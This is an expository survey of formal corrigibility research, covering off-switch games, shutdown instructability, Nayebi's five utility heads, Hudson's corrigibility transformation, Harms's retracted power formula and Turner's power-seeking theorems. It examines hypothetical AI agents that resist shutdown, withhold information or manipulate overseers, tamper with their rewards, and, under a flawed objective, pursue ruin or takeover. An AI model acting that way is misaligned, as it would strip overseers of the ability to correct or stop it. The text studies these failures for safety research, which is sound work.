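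Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases of this kind. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's first case, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with the error expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of all cases the result is −50, which lowers the human's expected value by 2.5. Every other outcome is worth at most 2, so the human's expected value is negative overall.

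Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because none of the values the faulty robot considers possible for the risky action would make shutdown better. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if a faulty robot can take a detour around the state in which the instruction works. A large reward for shutting down makes a properly working robot shut down too. A simple version of utility indifference works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's utility, but fails if the detour slightly raises it.

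All of this is consistent with the theorem, which assumes the robot has correct beliefs about the human's reward function. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button precisely when other assurances have failed. He would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify, that shuts the system down even if the system's prior and reward function contain large errors.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even without a programming error, a small chance of a misleading answer can lead an AI to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer has a probability ε of being misleading, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without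 asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

This figure depends heavily on which mistakes Alice makes. In Neth's example, she is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would hate as about one she hardly cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, and that the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, Alice answers wrongly about 6% of the time, but asking is still worth about 40.2, so Rob asks. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on an empirical claim about human error, which neither the theorem nor the counterexample can establish.

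Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the value of deferring to the value of free information, which an ideal reasoner never refuses. Neth points out that deferring also takes away an option, since Rob can no longer hear a refusal and book anyway. When ε is 2%, Rob would book whatever Alice said, so hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, while deferring is worth slightly less. An AI might refuse even free information. Good's theorem, the standard result on the value of information, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, and a realistic agent would allow for some chance of updating wrongly.

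One reply is that a robot should not always defer to people who are often wrong. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is reasonable if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to save designers from having to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. Neth sees a general dilemma: strong assumptions about an agent's reasoning allow interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions don't allow anyone to prove much.

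### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt define corrigible behaviour without assuming anything about the agent's reasoning. They call their property shutdown instructability, and it has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has lower expected utility for them than shutting down. The agent has to ensure this.
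- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution imply that the agent's behaviour has an expected utility of at least 0. Where continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would keep it running.

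Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance are equivalent to a form of human control called non-obstruction. This roughly means that the human does at least as well as under shutdown, even if their preferences and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. Their example of an agent that lacks this property is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It might still shut down at the right times by working out what the user values, but it would obstruct a user who just wanted to be obeyed.

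The definition leaves out some of what Soares and colleagues had in mind. It describes behaviour, whereas they wrote about what an agent tries to do. An agent might also cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human could let it continue because the total effect is good. Carey and Everitt acknowledge both points, but they also say a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition seems to allow an agent to do so. Suppose a plan is worth 10 or −4 with equal probability, and the agent knows which but doesn't tell the human. The human expects 3 and lets the plan go ahead, which counts as vigilant. If the agent had disclosed that the plan was worth −4, the human would have stopped it.

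Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which makes them hard to use in a design. Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. They note that anyone who had the true utility function could instead build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or penalties for irreversible effects.

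### Five utility heads

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to write the safety requirements directly into an agent's objective. It begins with a proposition that no agent maximising the discounted sum of one reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every MDP of a certain kind. In these MDPs, the agent observes only part of the state. An action called OFF ends all future reward, and an action called REWIRE permanently replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary one. Some catastrophic states have positive reward even though humans regard them as bad.

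The proof has three steps. First, the agent declines OFF whenever continuing is worth more than 0. Second, it chooses REWIRE whenever it can, because no untampered future gives as much reward. Third, if a large enough reward can be reached only through a catastrophe, the best policy is to go through the catastrophe. The first step is weak evidence of resistance to shutdown, because OFF is the agent's own action and nobody in the model has asked for it. The second step assumes that the agent values rewritten rewards as much as the original ones.

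Nayebi replaces the single reward with five utility functions, or heads, and suggests how developers of language models might estimate each:

| Head | What it measures | Informal requirement | Suggested proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching off | Defer to the overseer | Log-probability of a stop token |
| U₂ | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | Leave the switch alone | A measure of causal influence or reachability |
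| U₃ | +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, otherwise −1 | Don't deceive people | Factual accuracy, with retrieved documents as a check |
| U₄ | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals | Avoid irreversible side effects | Distances between internal representations |
| U₅ | Task utility, between −B and B | Do the job | A reward learned from human or AI feedback |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

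α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

Here |c| is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can give. If B is 10 and |c| is 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 work. An agent that waits, lies, causes the largest possible side effects and gets the worst task result scores 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. An agent that acts alone, honestly and without side effects, and gets the best task result scores −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, which is still lower.

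Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a one-round off-switch game every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells only the truth, incurs no side-effect penalty, and otherwise maximises task utility. The theorem holds however unreliable the human is, because the agent is rewarded directly for waiting, so it would wait even for the toddler. The direct reward also removes the dependence on beliefs that Carey and Neth criticised.

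The weighted sum is still a single number. According to Nayebi, the no-go proposition does not apply because of the gaps between the weights, but the proof about REWIRE would also apply to this sum, since REWIRE would replace the whole sum with a larger constant. The problem does not arise in the theorems because no action in the games they cover does this.

### What the theorems take for granted

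Some of the informal requirements hold by construction. In Nayebi's game, a human's OFF reply to a waiting agent ends the game, so the agent has no opportunity to disobey. The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message with no side-effect penalty.

A theorem can be true even when one of its definitions is empty, as with the switch-access head, U₂, in the November 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as all those that result when the agent chooses OFF, or when a human replies OFF to a waiting agent. The switch is functional if a human's OFF reply leads to one of these states. Under this definition, the switch is always functional, even if someone has cut the wires, so U₂ is 0 whatever the agent does. Theorem 1 is still true because its proof needs only the fact that U₂ is 0 when the agent waits. The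 January 2026 workshop version repairs the definition by recording in the state whether the agent is on or off.

A truthful agent can also still manipulate. After maximizing the first four heads, the agent picks whichever remaining truthful message leads to the highest task utility, given how the human will respond. If the task reward is wrong, the agent has a reason to select the truths most likely to win approval. Nayebi replies that U₄ blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Much of the protection therefore depends on the auxiliary goals, which the designers have to choose.

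Corrigibility in this sense also does not guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and the overseer approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent waits, gets approval and takes the harmful action. Nayebi therefore uses Carey and Everitt's result to show that humans benefit on average if the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is harmless.

Theorem 2 allows for imperfect learning. It bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times ε₁ + 4ε₂, where ε₁ is the shortfall in the agent's planning and ε₂ is the error in its learned utility. The abstract describes ε₂ as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. The difference matters because the learned utility can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare emergency, when someone is most likely to want the agent to stop.

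Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create others, on the condition that every new agent inherits the same five heads. It requires three safety margins to exceed a bound on the value of everything that happens later. The smallest requirement to check is

|c|α₄ − 2Bα₅ > 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

Nayebi notes in an appendix that raising the weights cannot satisfy such conditions when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. But γ must actually be much lower than 1/2. The left side of the condition is less than α₄ because |c| is at most 1, and the right side is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ) because each of the first four weights is at least α₄. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 1/9, which means the agent cares very little about anything beyond the next step. The bound on the failure probability also contains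 the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. For any γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

The theorem's guarantee of net benefit is weaker still. It holds only if the worst expected task utility in a safe history is at least B, the highest value task utility can take. If that worst expected utility equals B, the permitted error is zero.

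The workshop abstract calls the work the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Nayebi proves the listed formal properties for a single round with perfect heads, but the multi-round results are too restrictive to justify calling the solution "complete" for agents that plan ahead. Nayebi says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models, and regards the remaining work as learning the heads accurately. But someone must first decide what an accurate head would measure. The log-probability of a stop token is easy to compute, but a model could assign it a high value while hiding the reasons a human would have for stopping the model.

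### Corrigibility as indifference to being updated

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility as a property of goals and treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. A goal is corrigible if the agent's set of optimal actions is the same whether the goal is guaranteed to persist or would change when someone sends a proper update signal, so the agent gains nothing by protecting the goal.

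Hudson also describes how to convert an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. The designer lets the agent reject updates without penalty, scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises only this immediate score. Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first reduces that by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. Doing the task and accepting updates scores 10.1, rejecting them scores 10, and unplugging the switch scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore does the task and accepts updates, even if it doesn't believe that the human knows better. In a small gridworld test, agents with the converted goal usually accepted proper shutdown signals and disabled improper ones. Agents trained in the other ways Hudson tried almost never did both.

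The definition doesn't require the agent to keep the human informed, and developers have to specify which signals are proper. It also rules out interference only when its purpose is to preserve the goal. If unplugging the switch earned the agent 1 because the parts were useful, the agent would unplug it whether or not its goal was safe, and the goal would still count as corrigible. Carey found the same gap in utility indifference.

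### One word for two properties

A 2019 paper prompted an online exchange about whether such papers should use the word "corrigible" at all. The paper listed six formal properties, five of them from Soares and colleagues, proved that a "safety layer" had them under stated conditions, and called agents with these properties corrigible. A critic objected that the abstract read as a claim about how advanced agents would behave once deployed. The critic thought the paper had shown only that its agents had a certain formal property, which in some situations might match what people mean by corrigible behaviour. One suggestion was to print the formal term in capitals and keep lower case for the everyday idea.

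The author answered that mathematicians routinely use a familiar word as shorthand for properties they have just defined, and that people who dislike a definition will complain however it is printed. The author had expected readers in 2019 to connect "corrigibility" with the 2015 desiderata, but later found that they understood the word in many different ways, and largely stopped using it in technical papers.

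They also disagreed about what counts as pressing the button. The critic asked how an agent would tell a human's press from a falling rock. The author had deliberately made the agent stop in either case, because a system for telling them apart might fail in an emergency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot, by contrast, defers only if the press reveals something about what the human wants. Both designs are defensible, but saying only that each agent accepts shutdown leaves out this difference.

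A distinct name and an explicit comparison reveal more than capital letters, which would not have exposed that difference or the empty definition of a functional switch. Carey and Everitt called their property shutdown instructability and compared it with each of Soares and colleagues' criteria, noting the forms of manipulation that their own definition permits.

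## A formal measure of corrigibility that rewarded ruin

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility is simpler than the lists of conditions in the previous sections suggest, because obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to be shut down all come from one property that people can grasp intuitively. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", the proposal that this property should be an AI's only top-level goal. The AI would do other things only because its principal, the person or group in charge, wanted them done.

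Informally, a corrigible agent in Harms's sense works to empower its principal to fix the agent's flaws and mistakes. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) illustrates this with short stories. In one, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This agent is not corrigible, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. In another, an agent finds a toxic by-product building up in a factory and suspects that the principal will order it to carry on regardless. This agent is corrigible, because it reports the problem anyway and leaves the decision to the principal. The stories use an invented word, "anapartistic", in place of "corrigible" because language models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and other distractions.

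### A formula for power

Harms regarded manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment, so he began by measuring power. In his informal sense, people have power over part of the world if their values shape it through their actions. (POWER, which Alex Turner and colleagues had defined earlier, is a different quantity.)

His example is Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. Her meals are then worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from randomly chosen values instead, her meals would be worth 13.3 to her, so her power is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise it to about 57. But if the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite,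 her power is 0, because her orders don't affect what she gets.

To get that last result, the formula has to separate what a person values from what their action expresses. It also averages over a fixed distribution of possible values, called Q, which favours simple ones. Harms fixed Q in advance because otherwise an AI could raise the score by making people's values more random. He then defined corrigibility as a product:

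corrigibility = (expected power under the AI's policy − expected power if the AI does nothing) × similarity

The similarity factor runs from 0 to 1 and compares the values the human is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have if the AI did nothing. It is meant to discourage brainwashing. Harms argued that an agent maximising this product would help the human express their wishes and would then act on them, including by shutting down when asked.

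*0. CAST* warned that the formula "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he meant by corrigibility, and he wrote at the time that making such measures central to training an advanced AI would be a grave mistake. He had more trust in people's ability to spot incorrigible behaviour in concrete examples. But a year later, Potham and Harms included reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility metric among their proposed training methods, and cited the 2024 formula for it.

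### Why the formula rewards ruin

In November 2025, five months after that proposal, Harms withdrew the formula because it rewards an agent for wrecking the world. To show this, he assumed that a human's action reveals exactly the values behind it, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. The formula for power then becomes

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are two value systems drawn independently from Q, and f is the AI's rule for choosing an outcome. The first argument of f is what the human values, and the second is what the human's action expresses. Each term is the worth, according to v, of the outcome f chooses when the human values v′. In the first term, which is added, the human acts as someone with values v would. In the second, which is subtracted, the human acts on v′.

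Suppose there are two equally likely value systems and three outcomes. Outcome A is worth 1 under the first system and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and R, for ruin, is worth −10 under both. One agent always obeys, choosing A or B as the human's action indicates. Another obeys only when the action conflicts with the values, and picks R when they agree.

| v | v′ | Always obeys | Picks R when action and values agree |
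|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Second | Second | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| First | Second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Second | First | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruin does not lower the agent's score. When they differ, the subtracted term is the value of the outcome when a human acts on their own values, and the agent gains by making that outcome as bad as possible. The formula therefore rewards obedience only when people act against their values. In practice, people's actions mostly match their values, so the agent picks R. It also picks R when a human wants it to shut down and tells it to.

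The agent can work against v without knowing v if it can find an outcome that almost any value system would hate. Harms had believed that the subtracted term was harmless because the agent could not see v in it and so could not work against v in particular. He later concluded that the agent might make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and torture people. The similarity factor does not prevent this, because in the one-step model the AI responds after the human's values are settled.

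The fault is easy to miss in a small example. If A and B are the only outcomes, no agent scores higher than the obedient one. But if there is a third outcome, worth only −0.1 under both value systems, an agent that picks it scores 0.55, while the obedient agent scores 0.5.

### How the error survived for 17 months

Harms noticed the flaw while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. *0. CAST* thanks nine people for early feedback or collaboration, including Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*. According to Harms, none of the researchers who read his work seemed to notice the flaw, but few people had scrutinised the mathematics, and as far as he knew nobody else at MIRI had vetted it seriously. Wilbin, summarising a podcast interview with Harms, reports that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility.

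Some readers did criticise the formula, but one detailed exchange was about the similarity factor. A commenter pointed out that the factor would stop the AI from protecting its principal against manipulation by others, since protection also changes the values the principal would otherwise end up with. Harms agreed and said that, in the limit, the AI might manipulate the principal on the manipulators' behalf.

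He had also nearly found the flaw himself. In 2024 he observed that an agent could raise its score by making worlds built for one value system look bad to the others, and wrote that the subtracted term probably needed more thought. But by that point in the argument he had assumed an agent that follows whatever instruction the human's action conveys. Queen Alice's servants follow either her orders or her body language, but unlike the ruinous agent, none of them compares the two.

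### Attempts to repair it

The simplest patch Harms considers is to drop the subtracted term and maximise E[v(f(v′, v))]. In the example, the obedient agent now scores 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But Harms had included that term so that a powerless person would have a power of zero. Suppose a compromise outcome is also available, worth 0.9 to both value systems. An agent that always chooses it, whatever the human does, scores 0 on the original formula and 0.9 on the patched one. If the human's action expresses their values correctly only 80% of the time, obeying scores 0.8, so the agent does better by ignoring the human. Harms similarly worried that an AI given ambiguous instructions would serve typical values instead, perhaps by accumulating power until the human made their wishes clear. The AI would still have some reason to help them do so.

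His other patch keeps a subtracted term but draws the human's values and action in it separately, so that they match only by chance:

E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′)) ]

The obedient agent scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25, so this also passes the original test. It fails a slightly different test that adds two outcomes, one worth 0 to the first value system and −10 to the second, and the other with those values reversed. An agent that gives each human the new outcome worth 0 to them scores 5, because the other value system assigns that outcome −10, although every human would have preferred A or B. Harms rejected this patch because it was more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't seem to capture the meaning of power.

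One reader suggested halving the subtracted term, and expected this to stop the agent from causing ruin but not from hoarding resources. The change prevents ruin with two value systems, where obedience scores 0.75 and ruin scores 0.5. It fails with three equally likely value systems, each with a favourite outcome worth 1 to it and 0 to the other two systems, because obedience then scores about 0.83 and ruin about 2.33.

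Harms discarded the formalism "except to use as a cautionary tale". He advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values, and says the most important lesson is not to trust his mathematics. *0. CAST* now includes a note that the attempt "failed catastrophically".

### Whether the formula mattered

Harms still supports the informal proposal. He thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values as a whole, and that developers are more likely to recover from narrowly missing it. But the retraction weakened his case for reaching corrigibility step by step. In 2024 he suggested that a nearly corrigible agent would help its developers correct it, like a ball rolling into a basin. He now says that an agent could behave almost corrigibly and still need an entirely different architecture to become fully corrigible. Developers might also remove every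 visible symptom of incorrigibility without removing the cause.

He credits these points partly to Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, posted five days before the retraction, Gillen agrees that corrigibility is a very good target. But he objects to finding ways an agent is not corrigible and patching them, a method he does not expect to work as engineering.

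One supporter of CAST, reviewing it after the retraction, had paid little attention to the formula and saw no clear reason why formalism would matter for current ways of building AI. This reviewer took the main point to be that mixing corrigibility with other top-level goals is unsafe. The commenter who criticised the similarity factor had taken the formal difficulties more seriously, well before the retraction. CAST had seemed to make understanding human values unnecessary, but the formula needed an account of which changes to a person's values count as manipulation, and nobody had one. Harms apologised for raising expectations, but maintained that developers would not need to understand human values in advance.

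The supporter is right that developers can train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour without any formula. But *0. CAST* also said that the intuitive notion could be "straightforwardly leveraged" to build a formal measure, and success would have been good evidence that the notion is as simple as Harms thinks. The failure removes that evidence, though the notion may still be simple. The commenter's objection also applies to examples, since a dataset could mix several ideas of manipulation and the AI could learn any one of them by chance. Harms's answer was to start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else.

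Harms is now the sole manager of a fund for corrigibility research, which he describes in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026). A benchmark, like a formula, can fail to capture corrigibility, and the fund's award announcement, *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), acknowledges that AI companies might use a benchmark developed with the fund's money to make their systems seem corrigible when they are not.

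### Theorems about a bad formula

Lean would have accepted Harms's formula as a definition, along with proofs of some theorems about the simplified version. For example, an agent that ignores the human's actions gives the human zero power, and an agent that always obeys never gives the human negative power. Both theorems fit the informal idea of power, so proving them might reasonably have made someone more confident in the formula.

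A third theorem is just as easy to prove. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and value systems, and every value system has nonzero probability under Q. Then, whenever the human's action matches their values, an agent that maximises the formula picks an outcome with the lowest Q-weighted average worth to all the other value systems. This is because pairs in which v and v′ are the same cancel, and in every other pair the outcome f(v′, v′) appears only after the minus sign. Nobody who read this theorem would want to build the agent it describes. The first two theorems concern kinds of agent that Harms already had in mind, while the third identifies the agent that scores highest on the formula. Lean could have checked this third theorem in 2024 if anyone had thought to state it.

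## The formal definition of power

Harms wanted to measure the power that an AI gives to a person. Alex Turner had earlier tried to measure the power that an agent itself has. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) takes power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a deactivated agent has no power.

Turner needed the definition for instrumental convergence, an argument about AI risk. According to this argument, some actions help with so many goals that agents with very different goals will take them, much as travellers to most distant places start by driving to an airport. If gaining power is one of these actions, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. Some established researchers had objected that this attributes human motives to machines, and Turner hoped to settle the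 matter with theorems.

### Average optimal value

POWER is roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect from a given state if it received a reward function at random and then behaved optimally:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s) is the value of an optimal policy for R that starts in state s, and E averages over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor 1 − γ stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. With this factor, a reward of 1 at every step counts as 1 in total, whatever γ is. Dividing by γ compensates for the one-step delay before the first reward the agent can influence. The result is on the same scale as the rewards.

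The robot from the first section can stay on or switch itself off permanently. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once off, the robot can only receive the off state's reward, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. From the on state, it can choose whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so the on state's POWER is 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1).

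Turner tested the definition by proving that it has properties power ought to have. POWER is lowest in states with only one possible future, falls if the agent has to wait before it can choose, and is equal for states in symmetrical positions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also compares POWER with an older measure, empowerment, which in simple worlds is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, empowerment depends on whether that number of steps is odd or even, while POWER approaches a single value as γ approaches 1.

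Turner and colleagues also describe a case that counts against their own definition. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, yet it seems wrong to say they have the power to win. POWER includes the win because it assumes an agent that always finds the optimal policy. In their model of this problem, state L leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. State R leads to three, but two of those require one exact action each, out of an astronomical number of possible actions. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 2/3 for L and 3/4 for R. For an agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions, R offers only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. They therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about, though their main theorems use the original.

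### The 2019 correction

The abstract of the 2019 paper reported a proof that "optimal policies tend to seek power over the environment". That claim rested partly on the paper's last theorem, which divides the POWER of a starting state among the courses of action available there. Each course contributes the probability that it is optimal multiplied by the average reward it collects when it is optimal. The theorem states that if one set of courses contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal.

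Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out to Turner that he had misinterpreted this result. Calculating a contribution requires already knowing how likely the course is to be optimal, so the theorem can't be used to predict what agents will do. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" in his correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019). The theorem also concerns contributions to the POWER of the state the agent is leaving, whereas an agent that seeks power would head for states with a lot of it.

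Shah suggested an example in which the two differ. A student can go to trade school, which leads to one career, or to college, which leads to two others. After trade school, the student can still go to college. Only the careers carry rewards, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the student is very patient.

| First step | Careers still open | POWER after this step | Share of reward functions for which it is optimal | Contribution to POWER at the start |
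|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3 | about 3/4 | 1/3 | about 1/4 |
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | about 1/2 |

Trade school leaves more careers open, so it has more POWER. But the three careers are equally likely to be best, and going straight to college is the quickest way to two of them, so most optimal students choose the option with less POWER. The theorem still holds. College contributes twice as much as trade school, which implies only that college is at least as likely to be optimal.

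Turner softened the claims in his earlier post and wrote that he knew of no error in the proofs. He still thought there was a good chance of proving that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. A year later, in *2019 Review Rewrite*, he reported that this is false in general, and that one counterexample doesn't depend on his formal definition of power. On the podcast AXRP, he gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. They could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place, but for almost every destination it is better to go there immediately.

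The review also led Turner to change a term. He had called an action instrumentally convergent if it was very probably optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. Andrew Critch, later a co-author of the 2021 paper, asked what was converging, since the definition involved no limiting process. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental", although many readers already knew the older phrase.

### Permutations and "most"

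The 2021 paper replaces the general claim with conditions on the environment that are sufficient for it. Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently, or stay on and settle in one of two states, A and B. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state it ends up in matters. One possible reward function gives 10 to shutdown, 5 to A and 0 to B. Its orbit is the set of all reward functions that assign the same numbers to the states in some order:

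| Shutdown | A | B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six cases. (The starting state has a reward too, but including it would multiply all the counts by the same number.) The pattern doesn't depend on the particular rewards. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. This pairs each of the top two rows with one of the next two, so a majority of cases can never favour shutdown. The last two rows are unpaired because the agent has a second way of staying on.

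The general theorem concerns long-run patterns, meaning the share of time that an agent eventually spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns that are available from the same starting state. Turner and colleagues require two things:

- There is a way of swapping pairs of states that turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
- Any other pattern that is the unique best for some reward function shares no states with the patterns in D or D′.

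The conclusion is that, for most reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal pattern. If D also contains a pattern that is uniquely optimal for some reward function and has no counterpart in D′, the reverse is false. In the example, D′ is shutdown and D consists of settling in A or in B. So agents of this kind tend not to end up in any one final state. Since they can't leave shutdown, they tend to avoid entering it.

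"Most" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English. It requires that in every orbit, D does strictly better than D′ in at least as many cases as it does strictly worse. An equal split is enough, and ties count for neither side. If A and B are worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0, the orbit has three members. Staying on is optimal in all three, but shutdown is equally good in two of them, so only one case distinguishes the options. The count also gives every permutation the same weight, although, as the paper notes, people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The difference in likelihood matters for trained systems. These systems also need not be optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the theory to other kinds of decision-making.

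This theorem does not involve POWER, but a companion result does. Again for most reward distributions, a state with more long-run patterns available has at least as much POWER. When an agent has to choose between two separate sets of outcomes, the choice with more options therefore tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The student is not choosing between separate sets, because the college careers are available by either route.

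A critic of the paper described another environment, where optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown but don't tend to seek POWER. It is a one-way street with five states. A car can stay where it is or drive on to the next state, and the last state is equivalent to shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient driver, POWER is 5/6 in the first state, 4/5 in the second, and lower in each later state. Yet the first state is the best of the five for only 1/5 of reward functions. For the other 4/5, the optimal choice is to drive on and lose POWER. Turner answered, correctly, that most optimal drivers still stop before the last state, as the theorem predicts.

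### What counts as a state

All these results depend on counting states, so they can change when someone describes the same situation differently. The 2021 paper uses the video game Pac-Man as an example of shutdown avoidance. It assumes that when a ghost kills the player, the game stops on a screen that shows the final position. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other final screens, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. He agreed that such agents were a poor model of a smart agent's behaviour in that case, and suggested studying agents that discount future rewards slightly.

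Extra states can also reverse the conclusion. If the agent in the shutdown example could choose among eight shutdown states that differed only in a serial number, a shutdown state would be best in 4/5 of permutations, so shutting down would be optimal for most reward functions.

The critic made a similar but more general objection. If the student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state, then no two histories lead to the same state. If the student also always has the same number of actions available, every state at a given time has an identical tree of possible futures. All these states then have the same POWER when rewards are independent.

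For example, suppose the on–off robot has two buttons, presses one of them, and nothing changes after that. If the robot is on, the buttons determine whether it stays on. If it is off, they do nothing, but a log still records which one it pressed. In both cases, the robot chooses between two final states, so its POWER is 2/3, even though in everyday terms the robot that is off has no power over anything except the log.

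Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that he no longer believed his results depended on subjective modelling choices. A trained policy takes in an observation and outputs an action. Once designers have decided how to encode observations and actions, the workings of the environment determine the MDP, provided the agent sees the whole state. The claim that Pac-Man's death is really five googolplex different states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to die immediately, because dying would give them so many choices.

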